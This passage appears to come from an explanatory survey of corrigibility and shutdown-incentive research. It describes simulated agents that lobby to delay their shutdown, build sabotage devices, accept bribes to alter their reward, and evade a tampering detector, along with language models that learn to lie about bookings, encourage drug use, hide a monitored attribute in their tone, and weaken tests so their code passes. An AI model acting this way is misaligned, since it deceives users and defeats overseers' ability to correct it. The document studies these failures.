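Their sixth theorem states this in general. Let v_N be the normal score the AI expects from a first action if nobody presses the button, and v_S the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. If action a scores ε higher than action b on v_N and δ lower on v_S, the AI prefers a, however small ε is and however large δ is.

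Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, because two of their five conditions are in tension. One requires the AI to build only machines that obey shutdown commands, and another requires it to otherwise maximise its normal score. Obedient machines usually take extra effort to build, so designers have to specify how much of the normal score the AI should give up for them. Letting it give up any amount would be a poor choice, since the AI might then spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

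It is also unclear what shutting down should involve. Stopping work on a building site at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling a half-finished building would require parts of the AI to stay active for hours or days. Carey and Everitt mention an AI running an electricity network and one that has delegated its work to other agents. They suggest that an AI should ideally end its influence on the world and hand back control responsibly.

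The original definition of corrigibility covers this kind of upkeep. It requires an AI to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell its programmers about them. Later work often addresses a narrower problem. Thorstad points out that Thornley's version requires only that an agent shut down when someone presses the button and not try to cause or prevent a press. Thorstad also leaves repair and preservation out of his own discussion.

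### A standard for obedience

Carey and Everitt define a stricter standard, which they call shutdown instructability. A policy meets it if

- P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, so the AI is obedient,
- the person is certain to remain vigilant, asking for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse, and
- E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so the AI is cautious, and shutting it down wouldn't leave the person with negative expected utility.

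As before, H=0 is a request to shut down and U is the person's utility. S=0 means that the AI and any agents it has created have shut down, so an AI that shuts itself down but leaves those agents running has disobeyed the request.

Obedience is defined using the intervention do(H=0), so it covers even requests the person would never actually make. Carey and Everitt also define a weak version, which covers only requests that can arise under the AI's policy. Suppose a user enjoys a chatbot so much that they never ask it to stop. If the chatbot would ignore such a request, it still meets the weak definition but not the full one. The user would then be unable to stop it by asking if their tastes changed.

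Carey and Everitt call an AI non-obstructive if, after a person's values and behaviour change, the person is still at least as well off as they would be with the AI shut down. They prove that an AI is non-obstructive under every change that preserves the person's vigilance if and only if it is obedient and keeps the person vigilant. Weak obedience isn't enough, because even one request that the AI would ignore could turn out to matter.

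The building site shows why the obedience conditions in Propositions 16 and 17 matter. Proposition 16, on utility indifference, applies only if the AI can still obey a shutdown request after its first action. Strictly, this condition covers only first actions that would be best if no request were coming, but the AI picks those actions without regard to shutdown. Here the best such action is to write software that can't stop, so the condition fails and the proposition doesn't apply.

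Proposition 17, on causal indifference, requires only that at least one obedient policy exists. This condition is met because the AI can write software that stops. Over the two imagined cases, software that can stop scores 100 + 0 = 100 and software that can't scores 101 − 1,000 = −899, so the AI writes the stop function.

### Where the request enters the diagram

Causal indifference gives an AI a reason to maintain only part of the chain of correction. The design uses two imagined cases, one with a shutdown request and one without, and in both somebody sets the request, H, from outside. The AI has a reason to maintain what comes after H, because that affects how well it shuts down in the case with a request, but it has no reason to maintain what comes before H, which affects neither case.

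Suppose the wire between the button and the AI breaks. Repairing it lowers the AI's score by 1, and an AI that misses a request scores −5 instead of 0. If H stands for the person's decision to ask, the AI's scores without and with a request add up to 9 − 1 = 8 if it repairs the wire and 10 − 5 = 5 if it doesn't, so it repairs the wire. But if H stands for the signal that reaches the AI, the imagined request arrives whether or not the wire works. The AI then scores 10 + 0 = 10 without the repair, so it leaves the wire broken.

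The table shows whether each design gives the AI a reason to fix a fault, assuming the faulty part has no use in the AI's normal work.

| Fault | Utility indifference | Causal indifference, H is the person's decision | Causal indifference, H is the signal received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't know what the AI is doing | No | No | No |
| The button or its wire is broken | No | Yes | No |
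| The machinery can't stop | No | Yes | Yes |

Designers should therefore place H as early as they can, at the person's decision to ask. They can't use this method to make the AI inform the person, because what the person knows comes before that decision. The blank page and the broken wire are the same problem in this sense, but only the broken wire has an easy solution.

### An agent that protects its own correction

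In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) tries to keep utility indifference while giving the AI a reason to protect its shutdown behaviour. His example agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build either ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each step. An electric car always earns 1 point. A petrol car earns 2 points at first, but people gradually discover its drawbacks, and at the end of the sixth step they press a button that changes its reward to −2.

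The agent can also build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its capacity on lobbying people to press the button earlier or later. Before discounting, each step of delay is worth 10 points, while a step of lobbying loses 2. In Holtman's simulations, every uncorrected agent that could lobby did so to delay the press. He then corrected the reward by adding a term at the moment of the press, equal to what the agent could have expected under the old reward minus what it could expect under the new one. The corrected agent didn't lobby at any lobbying strength he tested.

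Holtman's main change is to put the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or something else can alter it. Soares and colleagues had kept it outside, where nothing could damage it, and he argues that this partly explains why their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman's agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, so it avoids becoming an agent that would act differently.

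This protects the shutdown rule as well as the normal one. Suppose the agent expects 100 under the normal rule and 50 under the shutdown rule. The payment is 100 − 50 = 50, which brings its total after a press to 100. If the agent corrupts its shutdown rule, it will behave worse after a press and earn perhaps only 30, as measured by the original shutdown rule. The payment is still 50, because it is calculated for an agent whose shutdown rule is intact, so the total falls to 80. Holtman proves that the agent therefore prefers to keep the shutdown rule as long as there is some chance of a press.

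The calculation changes if the agent's tools fail. If the electric car line breaks down, the agent earns nothing after a press. An agent with an intact shutdown rule would also earn nothing, so the payment rises to 100 − 0 = 100 and covers the loss. In one simulation, a fault was due to shut down electric production at step 10, and the agent could have prevented it by building one fewer car at step 3. It didn't, and after step 10 it could not produce anything.

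Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 whenever the score available under the shutdown rule would fall below 5. The penalty applies equally in the imagined futures used to calculate the payment, so it gives the agent no reason to change the time of the press. With this penalty, the agent prevented the fault. When it could build a second petrol line, it also chose a line it could stop over an equally expensive one it couldn't. The threshold only partly settles how much upkeep to demand, because it guarantees only a minimum. An agent whose shutdown score would drop from 50 to 6 still has no reason to prevent the drop.

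Holtman also tried a simpler remedy, giving the agent only 90% of the compensation. The agent then gave some weight to what would happen after the button press and chose the line it could stop, but it also began to lobby a little.

### What Holtman proves

Holtman concludes that, under certain conditions, his agent can meet all five criteria set by Soares and colleagues, plus a sixth about maintaining the equipment needed for shutdown. He supports some of these claims better than others. He proves that after the shutdown button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one that has only the shutdown reward, and that before then it acts exactly like one with only the normal reward plus the penalty. The proof assumes that the agent always keeps its reward function intact and that nothing else in the world reacts to which reward function the agent has.

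None of Holtman's agents has a reason to make a subagent stoppable if that subagent builds only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. He relies partly on the expectation that an advanced AI will keep control of such subagents anyway, since it may want to give them other work later. He also suggests penalties for subagents that can't be stopped, but these need a definition of which subagents count as the AI's own. For example, he asks what should happen to a club that the AI subsidises, where people build petrol engines for fun. The AI can stop the subsidy after someone presses the shutdown button, but it is less clear that it should close the club.

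The simulations use an agent that knows its small world perfectly. Holtman argues that the proof extends to agents that learn, but he didn't train one.

### The incentives that remain in the factory

The corrected agent is indifferent to the button, so a small side benefit can determine what it does. Holtman gave it one action that pressed the button and another that disabled it. The agent left the button alone when these actions reduced car production in that step by 1%, but was willing to take either action when they raised production by 1%.

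He therefore recommends making interference difficult. For example, an operations centre could keep sending the agent signed messages that allow it to continue under its normal reward, and the agent would treat their absence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the signature or steal the key. Signing protects the messages, but it does not stop the agent from interfering with the people who decide whether to send them.

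An outsider could also bribe the agent to remove the compensating term from its reward function. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars to do this. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the agent refused offers below about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a very large penalty would lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely events such as meteorite strikes. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, because the agent would give in to even an implausible threat to its reward function.

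Holtman found a stranger problem while working on the proof. The payment subtracts what an imaginary agent with only the shutdown reward would earn, so the real agent gains if the imaginary one does badly. The real agent could build a device that detects an agent with only the shutdown reward and sabotages its electric cars. The device would never go off in the real factory, because the real agent has the full reward function, but it would increase the payment. In simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier. Holtman's improved design calculates the payment using an imaginary agent that looks identical to the real one from outside, so the device can't tell them apart.

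He also reports that an agent can meet all six conditions and still lobby for other reasons, a case he discusses in a follow-up. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the stop button with an input terminal that lets people repeatedly revise the agent's goals or switch it off.

The factory agent also has no reason to inform anyone. Holtman considers it an advantage that a corrected agent doesn't care how long society takes to discover and correct its bad behaviour, because an uncorrected one would try to delay this. But the same indifference means that an agent that knew about the drawbacks of petrol cars would gain nothing by telling people before they found out for themselves.

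### Learning what the person wants

An AI that tries to learn and satisfy a person's preferences does have a reason to ask the person before acting. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person, and only the person knows which. If the AI goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0. If it lets the person stop the plan, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The AI therefore benefits from a working off switch and from a person who understands the plan well enough to use it correctly. This is the idea behind the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

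The AI has less reason to ask a person as it becomes more confident. If it thinks the plan has a 99% chance of being good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking a perfectly reliable person is worth 9.9. If the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, asking is worth 9.4, so the AI goes ahead. This is the right choice if the 99% is accurate, but people need an off switch most when the AI's estimates are wrong.

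Carey gives an extreme case, in which a sign error makes the AI value a harmful plan. The AI prefers that plan whatever the person tells it, so it ignores a request to shut down unless programmers have hard-coded it to obey.

A trial period doesn't reliably catch such faults. In one proposal that Carey discusses, the AI follows instructions for a while and takes over only if its model has predicted them accurately. Suppose the AI can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It predicts the label correctly every time, passes the test, and then always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will permanently ignore shutdown requests.

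*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds another condition from the off-switch literature, which is that the AI must have no better way to get the same information. It notes that an AI with other sources may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to shut down.

An AI that learns preferences may even manipulate people to serve them. Carey and Everitt describe a person who wants one of three actions, each equally likely. If the AI manipulates the person, their request shifts to the next action on the list, but the AI can still infer what they want from the request. Manipulation brings a small extra benefit in this example, so the AI manipulates the person and corrects for the shift. If it is wrong about how manipulation changes the request, the person's expected utility is −2/3. An AI that asked without manipulating them and followed their request would have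 given them 2/3, whether or not it was right about the effect of manipulation.

Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on as little of the system as possible. He proposes a small module, simple enough to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. The rest of the AI should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if its prior beliefs or reward function contain serious errors. Utility indifference doesn't provide that small incentive. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one.

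### Making vigilance a requirement

Carey and Everitt's constrained optimisation algorithm addresses both kinds of neglect by letting the AI pursue its task reward only through policies that are shutdown instructable.

The vigilance constraint can give the AI a reason to inform people. A person who knows nothing about the AI's plans can be vigilant only by asking for shutdown whenever there might be a problem, while a well-informed person can ask less often. Shutdowns usually lower the task reward, so the AI gains by explaining itself. But the constraint doesn't require the AI to be honest. Carey and Everitt note that an AI could manipulate a person into being vigilant, as long as it did enough good to make up for the harm.

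The obstacle, as before, is that exact constraints require the person's true utility function. Designers wanted to be able to correct the AI because they might have got its goals wrong, and an error in the utility function would now make the constraints wrong too.

Caution may be easier to approximate than vigilance. Researchers have developed penalties that favour small or reversible effects without requiring a full account of what a person values. For vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest training an AI to describe the consequences of its plans in detail. But their result on changes of mind requires vigilance with probability one, and they expect some existing methods to fall short.

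### Recent proposals for keeping oversight working

Another approach, described in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), is to give the agent separate objectives for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch and telling the truth, and to rank all of these above its task. On the building site, this agent would write the stop function even if it took 50 points of work instead of 1. But if telling the truth means only avoiding false statements, the agent could still hand in a blank page. A strict ranking also brings back the worry about an AI that keeps rechecking its switch, since no amount of task reward can outweigh a slight improvement in access.

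The paper argues that some separation of this kind is necessary. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the original conditions in every world of a class where the agent can either shut down or permanently replace its future rewards with a high constant. This seems compatible with Holtman's result, because his agent uses its present reward function to judge such a replacement and would normally reject it.

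*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead gives a method for converting any goal, even one unrelated to a person's preferences, into a goal that accepts updates. It argues that Holtman's correction has problems when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself or the shutdown signal, and claims that its own method still works in that case.

Even a person with a working shutdown button can't watch everything an AI does. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their standard requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use human oversight if it is scarce. It also cites a result by Garber and colleagues that an AI with private information may resist shutdown even when it shares the person's goals, because it may know that the request is a mistake. An AI that had shared everything it knew would lose that reason to resist, but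 an indifferent AI has no incentive to share what it knows.

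## Can these objectives be used on models trained today, and how would one check?

No developer appears to have reported a deployed system trained on utility indifference, a counterfactual oracle's score or a path-specific objective. Developers can still approximate parts of these designs, because they control which consequences of a model's output affect its reward. They choose who grades an answer, what the grader has seen before grading it, and which earlier steps the grade reinforces. They have to test separately whether the resulting model has stopped steering people.

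### The objective and the trained model

The theorems about these designs describe an agent that is optimal for a stated objective. A language model instead learns to predict text that people wrote, and reward training then adjusts what it has learned.

Suppose developers train a language model as the adviser and use the path-specific score, under which the plain report beats the slanted one by 1 point. The model may already have learned from sales copy to play down risks. Training removes this habit only if the model sometimes writes a plain report, and perhaps only in the kinds of cases that training covers. On an unfamiliar project, the model may slant its report again, even though the objective never rewarded approval.

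*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning to imitate human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives too, and that rewards based on people's reactions then add to the problem. Similarly, *MONA* cautions that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue goals that its reward training never encouraged.

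The learning algorithm also affects how often an agent tampers with its feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained two agents on the same feedback with versions of Q-learning that differed only in a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. The agent with the correction tampered with its feedback in 12% of episodes, compared with 19% for the agent without it. The paper therefore analyses which policy the algorithm settles on and whether its average update moves towards actions the supervisor really prefers. Its proofs don't cover how a neural network generalises to new situations.

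### Rating an action the AI didn't take

Uesato and colleagues' method, decoupled approval, has the AI draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The AI carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose the manager rates the adviser's reports and, without flattery, would give a plain report 6 and a slanted one 5. The slanted report also flatters her, which adds 3 to the next rating she gives. If she rates each report right after reading it, the slanted one gets 8 and the plain one gets 6, so training reinforces the slanted one.

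Now suppose the adviser sends each kind of report half the time, and she rates a separate draft. Her good mood adds 1.5 on average to either kind of draft, because the draft she rates doesn't depend on the report she received. The plain draft averages 7.5 and the slanted one 6.5, so the plain one still scores 1 point higher.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally. It doesn't cover what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings of similar actions only. If a slanted report makes the manager rate slanted drafts 3 points higher but leaves her view of plain ones unchanged, slanted drafts average 5 + 3q, where q is the share of slanted reports she receives. That exceeds the plain drafts' rating of 6 once q passes one third. Below that point, training still favours plain reports. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method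 can work when such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. In the table, policy gradient is a training method that makes highly rated actions more likely.

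| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
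| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain from it. Decoupled approval with policy gradient matches that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval and ignoring future rewards. Decoupling removed much of the tampering that remained.

Experiments with the penalty also give some support to the earlier argument against penalising manipulation. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

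The results are averages over only two training runs per method, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. The agent could corrupt the record of a rating, but there was no person whose opinion it could change.

### Approval in place of outcomes

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) addresses influence that earns reward only later. An adviser trained without it, reporting every month, could flatter the manager in January to make her easier to persuade in March. MONA reinforces the January report only with the reward for that report, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the report will be, so rewards in March don't reinforce the flattery.

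The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Over ten training runs, ordinary training produced easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

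In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide on the loan. In the data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and almost never set off the monitor. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality on the form made little difference to its decisions. Both results held across five training runs.

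The third task took place in a small grid, where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent could block the camera with one box and collect two rewards. Agents that optimised further ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. A fourth experiment, with bidders in repeated auctions, was inconclusive because bidders trained in the ordinary way never settled into the collusion the researchers expected.

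The method gives up effective strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. How much is lost depends on how good the overseer's approval is. The paper proves that approval from a perfect forecaster would lose nothing, and that approval based on an expert's expected results would make the agent at least as good as the expert. Even so, it advises against using MONA on current systems, because developers can probably still detect and correct this kind of cheating before it does catastrophic harm.

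The overseer also has to judge a step before seeing its results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers ran a frozen copy of the model to see what decision followed from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. If reviewers graded the adviser's report after hearing whether the manager had approved, they would likewise reinforce slanting. Predicting the reward instead of judging the work can have the same effect. Reviewers who graded a slanted report highly because they expected it to win approval would also reinforce the slant.

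| Method | Path through a person that it cuts | Path that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The report sent changes the rater's general mood or standards, which changes that report's own rating | The wording of a draft changes the rater's opinion of it, or a report raises ratings for drafts like it |
| MONA | Today's report changes what a person believes or decides later, which changes later rewards | Today's report persuades the rater to approve of it |

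Decoupled approval also ignores future rewards, so it cuts the same path as MONA. Neither method stops a model from telling raters what they want to hear in a single answer. *MONA* states this limit for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

### What training on user feedback can produce

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how quickly a model can learn to exploit the remaining path. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Its conversations with these users began from about 128,000 prompts in four settings.

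| Setting | Model replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | To encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use |
| Booking a trip | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

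The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety data had little effect on the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests were often unchanged after the harmful training, including when 2% of users were exploitable.

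MONA would probably have helped with only part of this. The therapy and political conversations each contained a single model reply, so there were no later rewards to ignore. In the advice setting, the model gained because users who took the risk had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. MONA does cut that path. Decoupled approval wouldn't help with a user who likes encouragement to take drugs, because that user would also rate a draft highly if it offered such encouragement.

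No real users took part in the study by Williams and colleagues. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, who trained models on ratings meant to stand in for paid evaluators, tested them on people, and found similar but milder effects. Both studies are from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. Later experiments with people, such as Hackenburg and colleagues' work on persuasion, have mostly measured what an AI can do when it is instructed to pursue an aim.

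### Changing only the stake

A stake test checks whether an AI's interest in a decision shapes what it tells people. Testers can keep the facts and the request the same, change only what the AI gains from the decision, and compare the messages. Suppose the original adviser can send a plain, slanted or alarmist report, with the same chances of approval and 1-point deductions as before.

| Points for approval | Adviser with the original score | Adviser with approval held at 0.5 |
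|---|---|---|
| −10 | Alarmist | Plain |
| 0 | Plain | Plain |
| 10 | Slanted | Plain |

The adviser with the original score slants its report whenever approval is worth more than 2.5 points, so a test that compared only stakes of 3 and 10 would find no difference. Testers should therefore include positive, negative and zero stakes.

A real model's messages vary from one attempt to the next, so testers have to compare two probability distributions. A natural measure is the total variation distance,

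D = ½ × Σ |P(m | x, s₁) − P(m | x, s₂)|,

where x is the facts and the request, s₁ and s₂ are the two stakes, and the sum runs over every possible message m. D is 0 if the stake makes no difference to the messages and 1 if no message ever appears under both stakes.

Suppose an adviser sends plain reports 70% of the time and slanted ones 30% of the time when it has no stake, but 30% plain and 70% slanted when approval is worth 10 points. Then D = ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. If the two stakes are equally likely, someone who reads one report can correctly guess which stake the adviser had at most (1 + D)/2, or 70%, of the time.

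Long messages almost never repeat word for word, so counting exact messages would give a distance near 1 even if the stake had no effect. Testers can instead group messages by relevant features, such as the option they recommend and the risks they mention. They can also train a classifier to guess the stake and test it on new messages. If it is right 70% of the time, D is probably at least 0.4. Comparing two batches produced under the same stake shows how much difference to expect from noise alone. With 100 messages for each stake and a feature that appears in about half of them, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

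Averages can also hide the effect. If a model changes its messages completely for 2% of users and not at all for the rest, the average distance is only 0.02. Williams and colleagues' results are a reason to test each kind of user separately.

Testers can describe the stake in the prompt, for instance by saying that the company earns a commission. This measures how a finished model reacts to its operator's interests. To measure how training on an objective changes a model, they would have to set the stake through the reward instead, training several copies of the same starting model and changing only the reward for approval. They would need several runs for each reward, because even two runs with the same reward will produce somewhat different models.

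### What a difference shows

If only the stake changed, a difference between the messages beyond noise shows that the stake affected them. The description of the stake must therefore give the model no new information about the facts. A high commission, for example, might suggest that the product is poor.

A difference doesn't prove manipulation, because honest messages can also depend on the stake. An adviser with more to gain might warn the manager that it has an interest in her answer. The distance also doesn't show which way the messages moved, so testers should check which decision the messages favour and whether they are accurate.

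A low distance can be misleading in three ways.

The model may slant its messages whatever the stake. For example, the adviser that slants its reports to save work sends the same report however much approval is worth, so D is zero even though the report is slanted. Testers can detect this slant by comparing the adviser's reports with those from an independent source that has seen the same files.

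Accurate messages may also do harm, like the correct 55% forecast that causes a run on the weak bank. To detect this, testers have to measure what people believe or do after reading the messages. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured how beliefs changed among 1,035 people in the United States and Britain who discussed everyday questions with an AI assistant. The assistant had either a harmful hidden incentive, such as selling products or extracting personal data, or a benign one.

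Finally, the model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A test is harder to recognise when the model learned the stakes in training than when a prompt announces a commission. Testers can also hide their cases among ordinary requests, but neither step rules the problem out.

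### Recent experiments with stakes and loyalties

*Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026) comes close to a stake test. It used 25 fictional choices, such as one between two equally priced insurance plans for a device. One plan had a lower deductible and faster repairs, and the other covered liquid damage. The model was given a hidden instruction to push one option, inventing drawbacks for the other if necessary. A mirrored version of the instruction named the other option.

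When a single model received both the user's request and the hidden instruction, its advice tended to go against the target. The paper suggests that the model may have recognised or distrusted the motive and steered the other way, but notes that the experiment can't establish this. When the same objective passed through several agents, the direction of the advice reversed, so a developer who tested only the single model could misjudge the larger system. The direction also matters when interpreting D, which is large even for a model that systematically opposes its operator's stake. Because the instruction explicitly allowed deception, the experiment can't show how a model would respond to a commission that the prompt merely mentioned.

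*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) changes which company's model the AI takes itself to be. In one study, a model was instructed to be neutral and unbiased, then rated two proposals for security software, one powered by Gemini and the other by Claude. As Gemini, it rated them almost equally, at 5.75 and 5.74. As Claude, it gave the Gemini version 5.35 and the Claude version 5.74. That gap is a large effect, about 1.25 standard deviations, although it is only 0.4 points on the rating scale. The model's preference between two job candidates, one who had praised Gemini and one who had praised Claude, reversed when its identity changed, with effects of 0.64 and 0.35 standard deviations.

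The model gained nothing from these ratings, so the effect looks more like loyalty than a response to reward. This is a problem for all three families of design, because removing the reward for a decision wouldn't remove a preference the model acquired in some other way.

These experiments vary an instruction or an identity. They don't compare models trained on an ordinary score with models trained on a corrected one, so they can't show whether the corrections would work.

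### Predictors without a stake in the outcome

Another approach is to train a model only to predict, using data that its own answers can't affect. The most developed current proposal is the Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents as a safer path than superintelligent agents. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation LawZero, divides agency into the ability to act on the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. LawZero aims to limit the first two while increasing the third.

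Bengio and colleagues describe training such a predictor on data that records most text as claims somebody made. A developer's statement that a project is safe becomes "the developer wrote that the project is safe", and the predictor assigns a probability to the project actually being safe. The manager can then ask about the project itself rather than what a developer would say about it.

The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. If its forecasts change the world, the results can enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations, but they can't reinforce the predictor that made the forecasts. This rules out training on users' ratings and, less obviously, comparing several deployed versions of a model and keeping the one whose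 forecasts came true most often.

The design lets people read the answers, so some forecasts will still affect their own outcomes. Separate, inspectable code determines what to release. For the bank with two self-confirming forecasts, 5% and 95%, this code could select the safer one using a rule that people have checked. If no forecast is self-confirming, the code can select the one closest to being so. In the intensive care example, that would again be the forecast that leads to patients being denied extra care.

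A guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to hold back answers that seem likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To take invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such underestimation.

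This argument covers large harms that need many coordinated errors. It barely applies to the adviser, who can mislead the manager with one slanted report. It also excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between predictors, which caused problems for counterfactual oracles.

The main dispute is over the value of C. Critics worry that selecting for accuracy could produce a system with goals, since predicting people well may require the ability to plan as they do. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either appear in the predictor's written explanations or have to keep making coordinated errors, which would raise the predictor's training loss. They acknowledge that a network might encode beliefs that never appear in words, so their reply doesn't fully settle the matter.

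*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay, argues that the proposal would run into the same alignment failures as agents, and that the training method falls short in both theory and practice. The design specifies what the conversion of text into claims must achieve, but developers would still need a finished algorithm to do it. The safety argument also assumes a predictor that doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so developers can't simply apply it to their existing models.

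The near-term plan is more modest. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that a predictor without goals could improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they don't trust. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes a software patch and the predictor would forecast the patch's consequences. The paper treats this as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and controls on what the agent can do. Developers would have to be careful about using the monitor's output as a training reward, because the agent might learn to get past the monitor, as the apple-collecting agent did with its tampering detector.
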